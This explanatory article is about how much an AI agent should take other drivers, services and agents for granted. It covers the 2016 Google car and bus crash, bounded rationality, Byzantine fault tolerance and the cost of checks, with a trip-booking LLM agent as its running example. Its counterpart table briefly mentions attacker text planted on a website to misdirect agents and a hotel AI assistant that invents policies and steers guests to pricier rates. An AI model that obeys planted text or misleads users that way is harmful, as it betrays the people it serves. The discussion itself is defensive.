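# How far an AI agent should assume that people, tools and other agents will behave as expected

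## Why an agent has to assume something about others

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, such as a self-driving car or a large language model that books a trip by calling several web services. Almost everything an agent sets out to do also depends on others. The car needs other drivers to stop at red lights, and the language model needs the booking service to return real prices and the user to have meant the date they typed. No agent can work out in advance everything these parties might do, so it takes most of their behavior for granted. Economists, sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how much it should take for granted, and a small traffic accident illustrates most of the problem.

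On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving Lexus SUV was driving along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. It signalled a right turn at Castro Street and moved to the right side of a wide lane to pass cars waiting to go straight on, but sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path and it stopped. After the light turned green and a few cars passed, it began to edge back towards the middle of the lane as a city bus approached from behind. According to the accident report Google filed with the state, quoted in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the test driver saw the bus in the mirror and believed that it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later the car, moving at less than 2 mph, hit the side of the bus, which was travelling at about 15 mph.

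The crash, the first for which Google accepted part of the blame, injured nobody. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) put the damage to the bus at $2,000 to $3,000 and reported that the transit agency found its driver not responsible after watching the footage.

The car's sensors had detected the bus. "We saw the bus, we tracked the bus," the head of the project, Chris Urmson, said in an interview quoted in *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus* (Valvur, 2016). But the software wrongly predicted that the bus would yield, and the test driver expected the same, Claims Journal reported from Google's monthly report on the project. Google also suggested that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. The collision would not have happened if either party had done what the other expected.

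In that scene, the bus driver is the car's *counterpart*, meaning any person, tool, service or other agent whose behaviour affects whether the agent's plan works. The expectation that a bus will yield is a *default assumption*, which is what the agent expects of a counterpart when it has no particular evidence about it. The software had data on the bus's position and speed but none on this driver. Default assumptions save *planning cost*, which is the time, computation and money spent working out what to do, before and during action. They also save *checking cost*, which is what it takes to find out whether a counterpart did what the agent assumed. Game theorists call this monitoring cost. Here, checking would have meant a short wait, because a bus at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds and would soon have either slowed visibly or gone past. The plan to move out ahead of the bus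 had very little *robustness*, which is how well a plan still works when counterparts do not behave as assumed.

With hindsight the car should obviously have waited. But a car that waits for every approaching vehicle to prove that it will give way may stand behind the sandbags for as long as the traffic lasts. And the assumptions in Google's software had mostly held up. By the company's own count, which Pritchard reports, its prototypes drove about 400,000 miles on city streets between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision. Google's remedy was accordingly narrow. It changed the software to expect less yielding from buses and other large vehicles, and left the general habit of expecting other drivers to cooperate in place. (Engineers have since tried to write such expectations down as formal rules.)

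### Too many futures

The software can't work through everything the bus might do in time to act, because the possibilities multiply with each step. Suppose a counterpart can yield, hold its speed or speed up at each step, and the plan runs for 20 steps. That gives 3 to the power of 20, or about 3.5 billion, courses of events. A computer that evaluates a million of them a second needs just under an hour, which is far too slow for traffic, though perhaps fine for planning next week's deliveries. With a second counterpart that has the same three options, there are nine joint responses at each step and about 12 billion billion courses of events, and the same computer needs some 385,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could cover only about three more steps in the same time. The count also leaves out the agent's own choices, and it is possible only if someone has already listed the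 possible responses.

The economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* built a theory of choice around this difficulty. Economists of the time usually described a chooser who knows what each option may lead to, can rank all the outcomes and computes the best option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity, and proposed studying a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power a chooser has. Two years later he named it *bounded rationality*, which means choosing well with limited time, information and computation. Thinking is limited as well as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reprints an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it under the standard theory, even if the computing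 cost more than the prize.

Simon counted roughly 10 to the power of 24 legal continuations for eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game. In two positions he tried, a simple procedure brought the number worth examining below 100. The player first decides what would count as a clearly won position, and picks a move that leads to one if the opponent answers in a certain way. The player then looks for answers that would spoil the move, and tries another move if one turns up. The player therefore starts from a default assumption about the opponent and concentrates on testing it. Two positions are thin evidence for the size of the saving, and chess is a favorable setting because the rules limit what an opponent can do and every move is visible. The procedure also does not guarantee that a move of the desired kind exists.

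The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann reached a similar conclusion from the study of society in *Trust and Power* (the part on trust was first published in 1968). Luhmann observes that someone with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning, because anything might happen and no precaution would make more sense than any other. Even distrust depends on some trust, since a person who locks the door against burglars is relying on the lock. For Luhmann, trust is a way of reducing complexity. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can respond to, so people who trust "prune the future", in Luhmann's phrase, by disregarding some of those possibilities so that they can act.

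Luhmann's argument is theoretical, and he conceded in the preface that claims about trust were still far from having sound empirical support. It shows that in a complex world an agent must assume something about others, but not that it should assume the best. An agent can plan more easily once it rules out some possible futures, whichever ones they are. A car whose software assumes that no vehicle ever yields can plan just as quickly as one whose software assumes that they all do, though it will wait longer behind the sandbags. Whether an agent should assume the best depends on how often the kind of person, tool or agent it is dealing with fails, and on how serious a failure would be.

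Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes confidence from trust in a way that is useful to anyone building an agent. People out for a Sunday walk are confident that no car will leave the road and hit them, and they do not consider alternatives. Trust, for Luhmann, means taking a risk that one could have declined and will regret if things go badly, as when parents leave a babysitter alone in the flat instead of staying at home. Google's statement after the crash reads like that sort of regret, since the company accepted some responsibility on the grounds that there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. People can feel this regret only if they saw that they had a choice. Much of what an agent relies on is more like the Sunday walk, because its designers never noticed that they were assuming anything.

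### Other agents as part of the environment

The standard model of planning in AI has one large assumption about others built in, before its user adds any. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes a task by listing the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each state that may follow an action, and a cost or reward for what happens. Solving it means finding a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, with the lowest expected cost or the highest expected reward. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the world reached that state.

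With that simplification, the planner can treat all sequences of events that lead to the same state as one, and it can work backwards one step at a time. If a thousand states are enough to describe the traffic around the car, then 20 steps with three responses each take about 60,000 evaluations for each action the car might choose, instead of 3.5 billion.

The bus driver, however, has no separate place in the model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of how agents learn from rewards, describes the common shortcut, which is to treat other agents as part of the environment, one more source of unmodelled noise. Let s be the present state, a the agent's action, b the counterpart's action, and π(b | s) the chance that the counterpart does b in that state. The probability of the next state s′ is then

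P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

and the MDP contains only the left-hand side. The counterpart has become an average.

Some of the information lost in an average is easy to restore. Suppose that car drivers yield 95% of the time and bus drivers 40%, and that one vehicle in twenty is a bus. A model whose states do not record the type of vehicle will estimate about 92% for every vehicle, which is nearly right for cars but far too high for buses. Adding vehicle size to the state fixes this. Google's change to its software seems to be a fix of this kind.

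The counterpart's own view of the agent is harder to put back. From the bus, the Lexus was a car that had signalled a right turn and then stopped at the edge of the lane. A state made up of positions and speeds cannot represent what the driver concluded from that, so it gives a planner no basis for seeking ways to change the driver's mind before pulling out.

Drivers also learn from the cars they meet. A driver who brakes when a car noses out is reacting to the state, which an MDP can represent. A driver who has met timid test cars every day for a month, and no longer brakes for them, has changed π, so the model's probabilities are out of date. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main criticism of current AI research. An MDP holds its probabilities fixed whatever policy the agent adopts, while real people, institutions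 and programs adapt to what a deployed system does. The right model is then a *Markov game*, in which several players each have a policy and may change it in response to the others. The paper adds that an agent that relies heavily on a regularity in other people's behaviour gives those people a reason to change it. For example, if a car always pushes in because drivers always let it, drivers will learn to close the gap.

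An agent can sometimes plan well while treating others as part of its environment. If the others follow a fixed policy, even a random one, methods built for a single agent are enough, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when the others do learn, an agent that ignores this may never settle on a policy, but such agents can still perform satisfactorily in practice. Trivedi and colleagues themselves expect the simpler methods to keep working in narrow domains. Treating a counterpart as part of the environment therefore seems reasonable when the counterpart will not adapt to the agent before the plan ends. This is true of one bus driver on one afternoon, but probably not of all the drivers in a city over five years or of a competitor's pricing software.

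### Believing, planning for and checking

"Trust" can refer to what someone believes, what they plan for or what they check, and an agent needs to decide each of these separately. A shopkeeper who says "I trust my accountant" may mean that they think the accountant is probably honest, that they have put no money aside in case the tax return is wrong, or that they sign the return without reading it.

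An agent's belief about what others will do does not settle what it should do, because that also depends on its rule of choice. Suppose the bus has a 97% chance of yielding, by the software's estimate. Waiting for the bus means a loss of 1 unit from delay, while pulling out means no loss if the bus yields and a loss of 100 if it does not. Simon lists three classical rules of choice, and they do not all lead to the same action here. The first is for choosers who know what each action will lead to. If the planner rounds 97% up to certainty and applies this rule, the car pulls out. The second weighs outcomes by their probability, which gives pulling out an expected loss of 3, so the car waits. Under the third, max-min, the chooser assumes the worst possible outcome of each action, so the car also waits. If the chance of yielding rises to 99.5%, the expected loss from pulling out drops to 0.5,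 and the car pulls out under the second rule. Under max-min, it waits at any chance below 100%.

Philosophers draw the same distinction. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, quotes Julia Staffel on the difference between relying on a belief outright, which rules out the possibility that it is false, and reasoning from high confidence, which leaves that possibility open. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that people reasonably take things for granted in one setting that they would not in another, including things they do not believe. A caterer does this when cooking for all 80 invited guests despite feeling sure that a few will cancel. Courts do it with legal presumptions. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, describes a presumption as a practical instruction on how to proceed until someone meets a burden of proof, which a judge can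 follow without holding any view on how likely the presumed fact is to be true. Default assumptions are best read in the same way, as instructions for planning that evidence can overturn.

An agent may think a failure unlikely and still prepare for it, but a backup won't help if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the agent. Google did not expect its car to go wrong on any particular mile, yet a person sat ready to take the wheel, as California law required. That precaution did not help on El Camino Real, because the test driver was relying on the same assumption as the software.

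Checking whether the bus was yielding took no extra effort, because the Lexus was tracking it the whole time. But the plan apparently didn't treat a bus still doing 15 mph as a reason to stop while stopping could still help. By the time the car had started to pull out, Urmson said, "there was some momentum involved". Google afterwards announced a change that lowered the car's estimate of how often large vehicles yield. It could instead have left the estimate alone and made the car wait until the bus had visibly slowed.

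## Listing what a plan relies on and how each part can fail

The Lexus's plan at El Camino Real relied on the bus to slow down, the sensors to keep track of it, and the test driver to step in if the software got something wrong. Once these are listed, the next step is to note how each might fail. Engineers who build systems out of many computers call these notes a *fault model*. It describes how each part may fail and how many may fail at once.

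The same exercise works for an *LLM agent*, a large language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and acting on the results. Suppose a traveler in Lisbon asks one to book a trip to a two-day conference in Vienna for less than 700 euros. The agent needs to book a hotel room, and that part of the plan can fail in four ways. The hotel's booking system may stop responding. It may make a random error and confirm the wrong night. The hotel may put its own interests first, for example by overbooking because it expects some guests not to turn up. Or the listing may be hostile, posted by someone who has no hotel and wants to steal card numbers.

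These failures are roughly in order of severity, because the agent can take less for granted with each one. If a counterpart can fail only by stopping, everything it did send is still true. Random errors make its messages doubtful, but they don't follow a pattern, so a second look or a second source will usually catch them. Self-interested errors all lean the same way, and every hotel in Vienna may have the same reason to make them, so checking with another hotel may not help. A hostile counterpart can pick whichever error does the most harm and behave perfectly until then, though hostility also comes in degrees, depending on what the attacker knows and can do. Frequency is a separate question, and Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, expect machines to fall silent more often than they do something wrong.

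Computer scientists have worked out what a system needs to survive failures like these. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer use a scale that runs from machines that stop for good, through machines that lose some messages, to machines that may do anything. The last kind is usually called *Byzantine*, whether the cause is random error, self-interest or hostility. A system that can survive any message such a machine might send will work regardless of why the machine sent it.

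### Why three machines, or four

A bank might keep its account balances on several computers so that the service survives when some of them fail. Each computer holds a full copy, and all of them must process the same deposits and withdrawals in the same order. The bank needs to know how many computers to use if up to f of them may fail at once.

If the machines can fail only by stopping, the bank needs 2f + 1 of them. Liskov (2010) explains why in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. The group must be able to carry out a request while f machines are silent, since those may have crashed. But on a network like the internet, the silent machines may only be slow, and f of the machines that did handle the request could still crash afterwards and lose their record of it. So at least f + 1 machines must handle every request to ensure that at least one still has the record.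 Adding the f machines that may be silent gives 2f + 1. With f = 1, the bank needs three machines, and any two can carry out a request.

If the machines may do anything, it needs 3f + 1, as Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain. Let n be the number of machines. The group again has to go ahead after hearing from n − f of them. The silent ones may again be sound but slow, and then f of the machines that answered may have sent false answers. That leaves n − 2f true answers, which have to outnumber the false ones:

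n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

With f = 1, the bank needs four machines. The group waits for three answers, and if one is false, the two true ones outvote it. With three machines, it could wait for only two answers, and a true answer and a false one would tie.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, is the source of the term "Byzantine" and illustrates the tie with a commander who sends an order to two lieutenants by messenger. The first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but hears from the second lieutenant that the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander is a traitor who sent different orders to each. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant must attack in either case. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received "retreat" must retreat, so a treacherous commander can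 split two loyal officers. Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem, because each lieutenant can then compare three reports and follow the majority.

Signed orders would also help, since the second lieutenant could no longer invent a "retreat" order from the commander. Lamport and his co-authors show that loyal generals can cope with any number of traitors if signatures are unforgeable and missing messages can always be detected. Dwork and colleagues show that when nobody knows how long messages may take, a group needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f arbitrary failures, with or without signatures. A signature proves who sent a message but can't show whether a silent machine is dead or slow. Most agents that work over the internet don't know how long messages may take.

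The extra messages add more overhead than the fourth machine does. In Liskov's protocol for machines that fail only by stopping, the lead machine sends each request to the other two and each confirms it, for a total of four messages. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, the lead machine sends a proposal to three others (3 messages), each of those three reports what it received to every other machine (9), and then all four tell one another they are ready to commit (12). The total is 24, not counting messages to and from the customer. For f = 2, the totals are 8 and 84. The messages are small, however, and a file service that Castro and Liskov built this way ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one with a single copy.

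A designer can also add protection in smaller steps. The UpRight system, by Clement and colleagues, needs 2u + r + 1 machines to survive u failures of any kind, of which up to r may involve a machine doing something wrong. Surviving two stopped machines takes five machines in total. It takes six if one of the two may send false messages instead, and seven if both may. The prototype was also slower with more protection, handling about 11,100 small requests a second when set to survive one silent machine, but about 5,100 when that machine might also misbehave.

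An agent that only needs to look up a fact has an easier job than the bank, because its sources don't have to stay consistent with each other. If at most f sources are wrong or don't respond, the agent can query 2f + 1 sources and accept an answer once f + 1 of them give it. For the dates of the Vienna conference, with f = 1, it needs two matching answers from three sources.

All these numbers depend on a limit to how many sources fail together. Castro and Liskov assume that machines fail independently, and they recommend giving each machine different software, passwords and administrators to make that true. Three travel sites that copied the conference dates from the same press release count as one source. Bessani, Lung and Verissimo reduce the number of machines needed to tolerate f arbitrary failures to 2f + 1 by adding a simple trusted service. The service is small enough for engineers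 to verify, but everything then depends on it.

### When every owner could gain by cheating

Assuming a maximum number of faults is unreliable when the machines belong to different people. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) considers groups such as 500 students in a dormitory who store backups of each other's files. A designer might reasonably assume that no more than a third of the computers will break or be taken over by an intruder. But if every student can save disk space by secretly deleting other people's backups, all 500 may do it, and no limit on the number of faults will hold. If the designer instead assumes that everyone is selfish, a single broken machine that acts against its owner's interest can wreck the system.

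Their model therefore has three classes of machine: Byzantine, altruistic and rational (BAR). Byzantine machines may do anything. Altruistic machines follow the rules even when this leaves them worse off. Rational machines break the rules if and only if their owners gain by it. The design doesn't rely on any machine being altruistic. It assumes that at most (n − 2)/3 machines are Byzantine and treats the rest as rational, so following the rules has to benefit their owners.

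Several rules discourage owners from making their machines break the protocol. If a neighbor fails to send a message that is due, a machine sends it nothing more until that message arrives. A machine that is late must send an extra message as a penalty. Reporting a timeout takes as much bandwidth as passing on the longest possible command, so an owner saves no bandwidth by falsely reporting that a command never came. The machines also take turns proposing commands, which gives every owner a reason to keep the system going.

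Taking turns creates a conflict of interest, however. If the proposer is slow, the others finish the round without it and may record a blank in place of its command. They want to finish so that their own turn comes, but the proposer wants its command to go through and could delay them. Aiyer and colleagues solve this by excluding the proposer from the finishing steps. This requires one more machine, for a total of 3f + 2, or five machines when f = 1.

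The prototype could back up 100 megabytes in under four minutes, which is fast enough for a dormitory, but it relies on strong assumptions about the owners: somebody controls who may join, members value the service far more than what they give up for it, and rational members do not collude (the model counts colluders as Byzantine). The paper proves that no member gains by deviating alone under these conditions, but it doesn't test whether real students would agree. The threat of losing the service works only on members who want to stay. A hotel in Vienna that will never see the traveler again has no such reason to behave, unless it cares about its reviews or penalties from the booking site.

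### Systems built for the well-behaved case

A system designed to tolerate many kinds of fault can still collapse at the first one. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested several systems designed to be fast when every participant behaves correctly. These included Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, and Zyzzyva, which some of the same researchers had helped to build. The team compared these systems with Aardvark, their own redesign, measuring throughput in requests per second.

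| System | Everyone behaves | One faulty client | Lead machine delays its messages by 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | 4,853 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | 5,029 |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 37,340 |

The faulty client attacked the first two systems with a simple trick, attaching authentication codes that the lead machine accepted and every other machine rejected. In PBFT, this caused repeated changes of leader. Zyzzyva's design included a procedure for such disputes, but its programmers had never finished coding it. Throughput in a third system, Q/U, dropped to zero when 20 clients sent conflicting requests, even though none of them was faulty.

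Unfinished code explains part of these results, and the researchers chose attacks that they believed came close to the worst case. But they also had reason to blame the designs. A separate procedure for rare cases is complicated and rarely used, so nobody notices that it is broken. The slow lead machine exposed a flaw in the rules themselves, since it was fast enough to keep its position but slow enough to cripple the service. Amir, Coan and colleagues (2009) also found, in *Prime*, that faulty machines can slow such systems to a crawl without breaking their formal guarantees, which promise correct results and eventual progress. An agent's fault model should also include deadlines, because a traveler with a Thursday flight needs results before then.

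Aardvark's protections made its peak speed about 41% lower than Zyzzyva's and 37% lower than PBFT's, mostly because of the digital signatures on clients' requests. Without them, Aardvark reached 57,405 requests a second. Replacing the leader regularly, which protects against a slow lead machine, reduced speed by only about 3%. Aardvark still slowed to 7,873 requests a second when one client flooded the network with junk, while PBFT and Zyzzyva crashed.

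The 41% also overstates what most users would notice, because the test requests involved no real work. Clement and colleagues calculate that if each request needed 100 microseconds of processing, a protocol with twice PBFT's overhead would lower the total rate by only about 12%. For an LLM agent that waits several seconds for each tool to reply, a signature would add very little time, though a question to the traveler could delay it for hours.

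### Who does the checking

Someone has to decide which side checks each item on the list, and programmers disagree about this. In *design by contract*, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed, programmers specify what each part of a program requires from its caller and what it delivers in return, and only one side has to check each requirement. If a payment routine requires a positive amount, the caller checks the amount and the routine does not. In *defensive programming*, the routine checks anyway, in case the caller didn't. Double checks catch more mistakes, but they take time, add code that may itself be wrong and make it harder to tell which side is at fault for a failure. Design by contract seems the better default between parts of a program that one team writes and can repair. It is a poor fit where the caller gains by breaking the contract, as a customer could by making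 their browser report a lower price to an online shop.

For programs that are written by different organizations and communicate over the internet, the best-known advice comes from Jon Postel's 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol: a program should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Postel's reason was that people might interpret the specification differently. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), an Internet Architecture Board document, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) accept that this advice helped the early internet grow but argue that it does damage over time. If receivers tolerate a fault, the people who caused it never hear about it. Other programs come to depend on the fault, and eventually every new program has to tolerate it too.

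For example, TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, lets a browser or other client put optional fields in its first message in any order. The protocol also allows the last field to be empty, but some widely used servers broke off the connection when it was. Makers of client software therefore had to learn about the bug and follow an unwritten rule that the last field must never be empty.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend what they call "virtuous intolerance". When a message breaks the specification, the receiver should stop with a clear error, so that whoever wrote the faulty program finds out. This works only if enough receivers are strict and the people at fault can update their software. The Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some people doubted that the advice applies everywhere. One of the document's own examples supports the doubters. The standard for BGP, which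 networks use to tell each other about routes, once required a router to reset its whole connection after one invalid message. Many operators ignored this and dropped only the affected route, and a later standard set precise rules for doing so.

An LLM agent can accept almost any garbled reply, because it can guess what the reply was supposed to mean. If a flight service returns the date 04/05, the agent can read it as April 5 or May 4 and carry on, and nobody will notice the ambiguity until the traveler is at the airport. The agent should refuse to guess dates, prices and names on tickets, and should report the fault to whoever runs the service. A single agent's report is unlikely to change an airline's software, but refusing to guess keeps the agent from booking the wrong month. The agent can be more lenient about a hotel name that the traveler misspelled, because it can read the corrected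 name back to the traveler.

### The trip to Vienna, line by line

The table shows one way to fill in the list for the Lisbon traveler. The last column is a judgment about how bad a failure the agent should be ready for, and another designer might judge differently.

| Counterpart | What the plan needs | How it may fail | Worst kind to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler | The right dates and budget, and answers to questions | Types the wrong month; is asleep when a question arrives | Random error |
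| Conference website | The true dates and address | Still shows last year's dates; contains text that an attacker planted to misdirect agents | Hostility |
| Flight search service | Current fares for all suitable flights | Times out; returns an old fare; puts flights that earn it a commission at the top | Self-interest |
| Airline | A seat at the quoted fare | Cancels the flight; sells more seats than the plane has | Self-interest |
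| Hotel listing | A real room for the right nights | Goes offline; confirms the wrong night; overbooks; does not exist | Hostility |
| Hotel's chat assistant, another AI agent | The true cancellation terms | Makes up a policy; steers guests to a dearer rate | Self-interest |
| Payment service | One charge of the right amount | Falls silent after taking the money; charges twice | Random error |

Silence from the payment service can be expensive, even though it looks like the mildest failure in the table. If the agent sends a payment and hears nothing, it can't tell whether the service has stopped or is only slow, as with the bank's computers, or whether the money has already gone. The traveler may pay twice if the agent tries again, or have no room if it gives up. In Liskov's protocol, the client gives every request a number, which the machines use to avoid carrying out the same request twice.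 If the payment service supports this, the agent can reuse the first attempt's number when it tries again. It needs to know this before it pays, so the entry for the payment service should include "recognizes a repeated request".

Some entries also depend on each other. The agent might plan to confirm the fare on the airline's website, which could reveal that the search service is out of date. But if both get their fares from the same database, they can both be wrong at once. Similarly, the hotel's chat assistant isn't an independent check on what the hotel says, since the same business runs both.

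Like any such list, the table leaves out many assumptions, including that the train from the airport will be running and that the traveler's identity card is still valid. The train doesn't need to be listed, because the traveler could take a taxi instead. The identity card should be added, since a traveler who can't board the plane has no use for the other bookings.

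## Deciding whether a check or more planning is worth its cost

Before paying for anything, an agent booking the trip to Vienna could confirm every entry on its list by reloading each fare, messaging the hotel and asking the traveler to reread the dates. Most of these checks would find nothing wrong, and some would be more trouble than the mistake they guard against.

Whether a check pays depends on four numbers. Let q be the probability that a result is wrong, d the share of wrong results that the check catches, L the loss from acting on a wrong result, and c the checking cost. Without the check, the agent expects to lose q·L. With it, only the errors that slip through do any harm, so the expected loss falls to q·(1 − d)·L, but the agent pays c every time. The check is worth making when

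q·d·L > c

Suppose the agent is about to pay $500 for a nonrefundable room. About 2% of such bookings are for the wrong night, and a $1 check catches 90% of those. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9, so the agent should check. For a $20 museum ticket from a service that errs once in a thousand sales, the expected saving from the same check is 0.001 × 0.9 × $20, or less than 2 cents, so the agent should buy the ticket without checking.

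L can be more or less than the price. A mistake in booking a $20 train ticket to the airport can make the traveler miss a flight. L can be less because catching an error does not always undo it completely. If a replacement room costs $100 more, catching the error saves $400 rather than $500.

### False alarms and shared errors

A check can also reject results that were right. If it flags a share f of right results, and each false alarm costs A, the condition becomes

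q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·A

Suppose f is 10% for the $500 room. If the agent responds to an alarm by spending $5 on a second look, the right-hand side is $1.49 and the check is still well worth making. If it instead gives up a good room and pays $100 more for another, the right-hand side rises to $10.80, and the agent would do better not to check.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands, the typed instructions an agent gives a computer's operating system, before they run. Over 9,930 commands, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It works well where errors are common, but if only 20 commands in 1,000 are invalid, it will catch 19 of them and raise 98 false alarms. Its two simplest tests, which check the syntax and whether the named program exists, caught half of all errors with no false alarms.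 Every false alarm came from a third test, which compares a command's options with the named program's help text. At 20 invalid commands in 1,000, adding the third test is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 11 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Checks by a language model have the same problem and cost more. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares tools for detecting faulty citations and reports that using an LLM costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based programs. Letting the LLM call tools multiplied the cost by another two to five, without a matching gain. When few citations are bad, false alarms outnumber real ones, so LLM checks are worth their cost only in a narrow range of cases, such as when bad citations are common or when a person reviews the alarms.

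It is easy to overestimate d when the check and the source can make the same mistake. If an LLM has read 04/05 as April 5 and is then asked whether the date is right, it will probably read it the same way again. Or suppose the fare service and the airline's website do share a database, and 80% of the service's errors come from it. Checking the website catches none of those errors and 90% of the rest, so d is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. For the $500 room, a check that weak would save $1.80 instead of $9. A designer should therefore measure d on errors the source really makes, because errors planted for a test may be much easier to catch.

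### Small risks over many steps

An error rate that looks negligible in one step can ruin a long plan. If a plan has 50 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50). If instead all the failures had a single cause, so that either every step worked or none did, the plan would succeed 99% of the time.

Suppose the 50-step plan is worth $500 if every step works and nothing otherwise, and a check on a step catches 90% of its failures in time to repair them. Checking every step raises the chance of success from about 60% to 95%, which is worth $173, or $3.46 a check. But an agent that considers one check at a time, and assumes it will leave the other steps unchecked, values each check at only $2.75, because the other 49 steps may well spoil the plan anyway. If checks cost $3 each, this agent will make none, even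 though making all 50 would leave it $23 better off on average.

Errors can also pass from one step to the next. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain in which each step works from the previous step's output. Let g be the chance that a step makes a fresh error, and ρ the share of inherited errors that a check on its input removes. In a long chain, the share of bad outputs settles at

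g / (g + ρ − g·ρ)

If each step adds new errors at a rate g of 1% and there are no checks, every output is eventually bad. A check that catches half of the inherited errors holds the share of bad outputs to 2%, and one that catches 90% brings it down to 1.1%. Even a mediocre check achieves nearly all of the possible reduction, because no check on inputs can remove the new errors that each step adds.

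Checking every step can still be too expensive. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of LLM agents that work in several stages, found that a single check could multiply the cost of producing an output by up to 53.2 and the waiting time by up to 28.9. Checking only the final output is cheaper, but the agent then learns of an early mistake only after building everything else on it.

Checking a few well-chosen steps may be better than checking every step. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with a coding agent on 500 software tasks. To check a step, the system generated several possible next actions and a second model picked one. With checks at every step, the agent solved 76.0% of the tasks at 2.32 times the cost of running without checks. With checks at 4% of steps, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the cost. The difference in success is only three tasks, so the main benefit is the lower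 cost. The hard part is choosing which steps to check, and the project trained a small model to do this.

### Paying for thought

Planning costs time and money too, and an agent can apply the same reasoning to it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, developed a general version in the late 1980s, which they called the *value of computation*. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, summarizes it. Let α be the action that the agent would choose now, and α_S the one it would choose after a further piece of thinking S. Let U be how good an action's outcome is, and TC(|S|) the cost of the time that S takes. Then the value of S is

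V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|)

where E stands for the expected value. The agent carries out whichever computation has the highest value, repeats this until none has a positive value, and then acts.

Under this formula, thinking has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a second hotel looks $20 worse than the agent's favorite, and reading its reviews would show, with equal probability, that it is $60 worse or $20 better. The agent would switch only in the second case, gaining $20, so reading the reviews is worth $10 before subtracting the value of the time it takes. If the reviews could only show that the hotel is between $10 and $30 worse, reading them would be worth nothing, because the agent would keep its favorite regardless. The check rule is a special case in which the check changes the agent's action with probability q·d and each change saves L.

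Nobody can compute the formula exactly in most real problems, so Russell and Wefald simplified it. They assumed that the cost of thinking depends only on how long it takes. They also considered one computation at a time, and valued each as if the agent had to act straight afterwards. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they called the last assumption "untenable in general", and it is the mistake made by the agent that refuses every $3 check.

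*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) showed that an agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change its mind. But whenever such an agent finds another computation worthwhile, the best possible policy would also continue. On average, the best policy makes no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Knowing the truth about the second hotel is worth $10, so at 50 cents a computation the agent should average no more than 20.

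Even the simplified method worked well in the board game Othello. In Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), a program that chose its computations this way won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard search. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts leave out the time the program spent deciding which positions to examine.

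Othello programs can also consider moves without changing the board, but an agent on the web often can't explore its options without changing something. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the usual assumption that computations have no effects outside the agent. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies Russell and Wefald's approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It points out that such an agent may have to act to get information, and that a single tool call may both return information and change something. If an agent can only find out whether a room is free by reserving it, it has to consider what canceling would involve when deciding whether to check.

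Delay matters most when the situation gets worse while the agent thinks. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) considered a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, waiting may lead to cardiac arrest, but an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold, which it can calculate from how bad each outcome would be.

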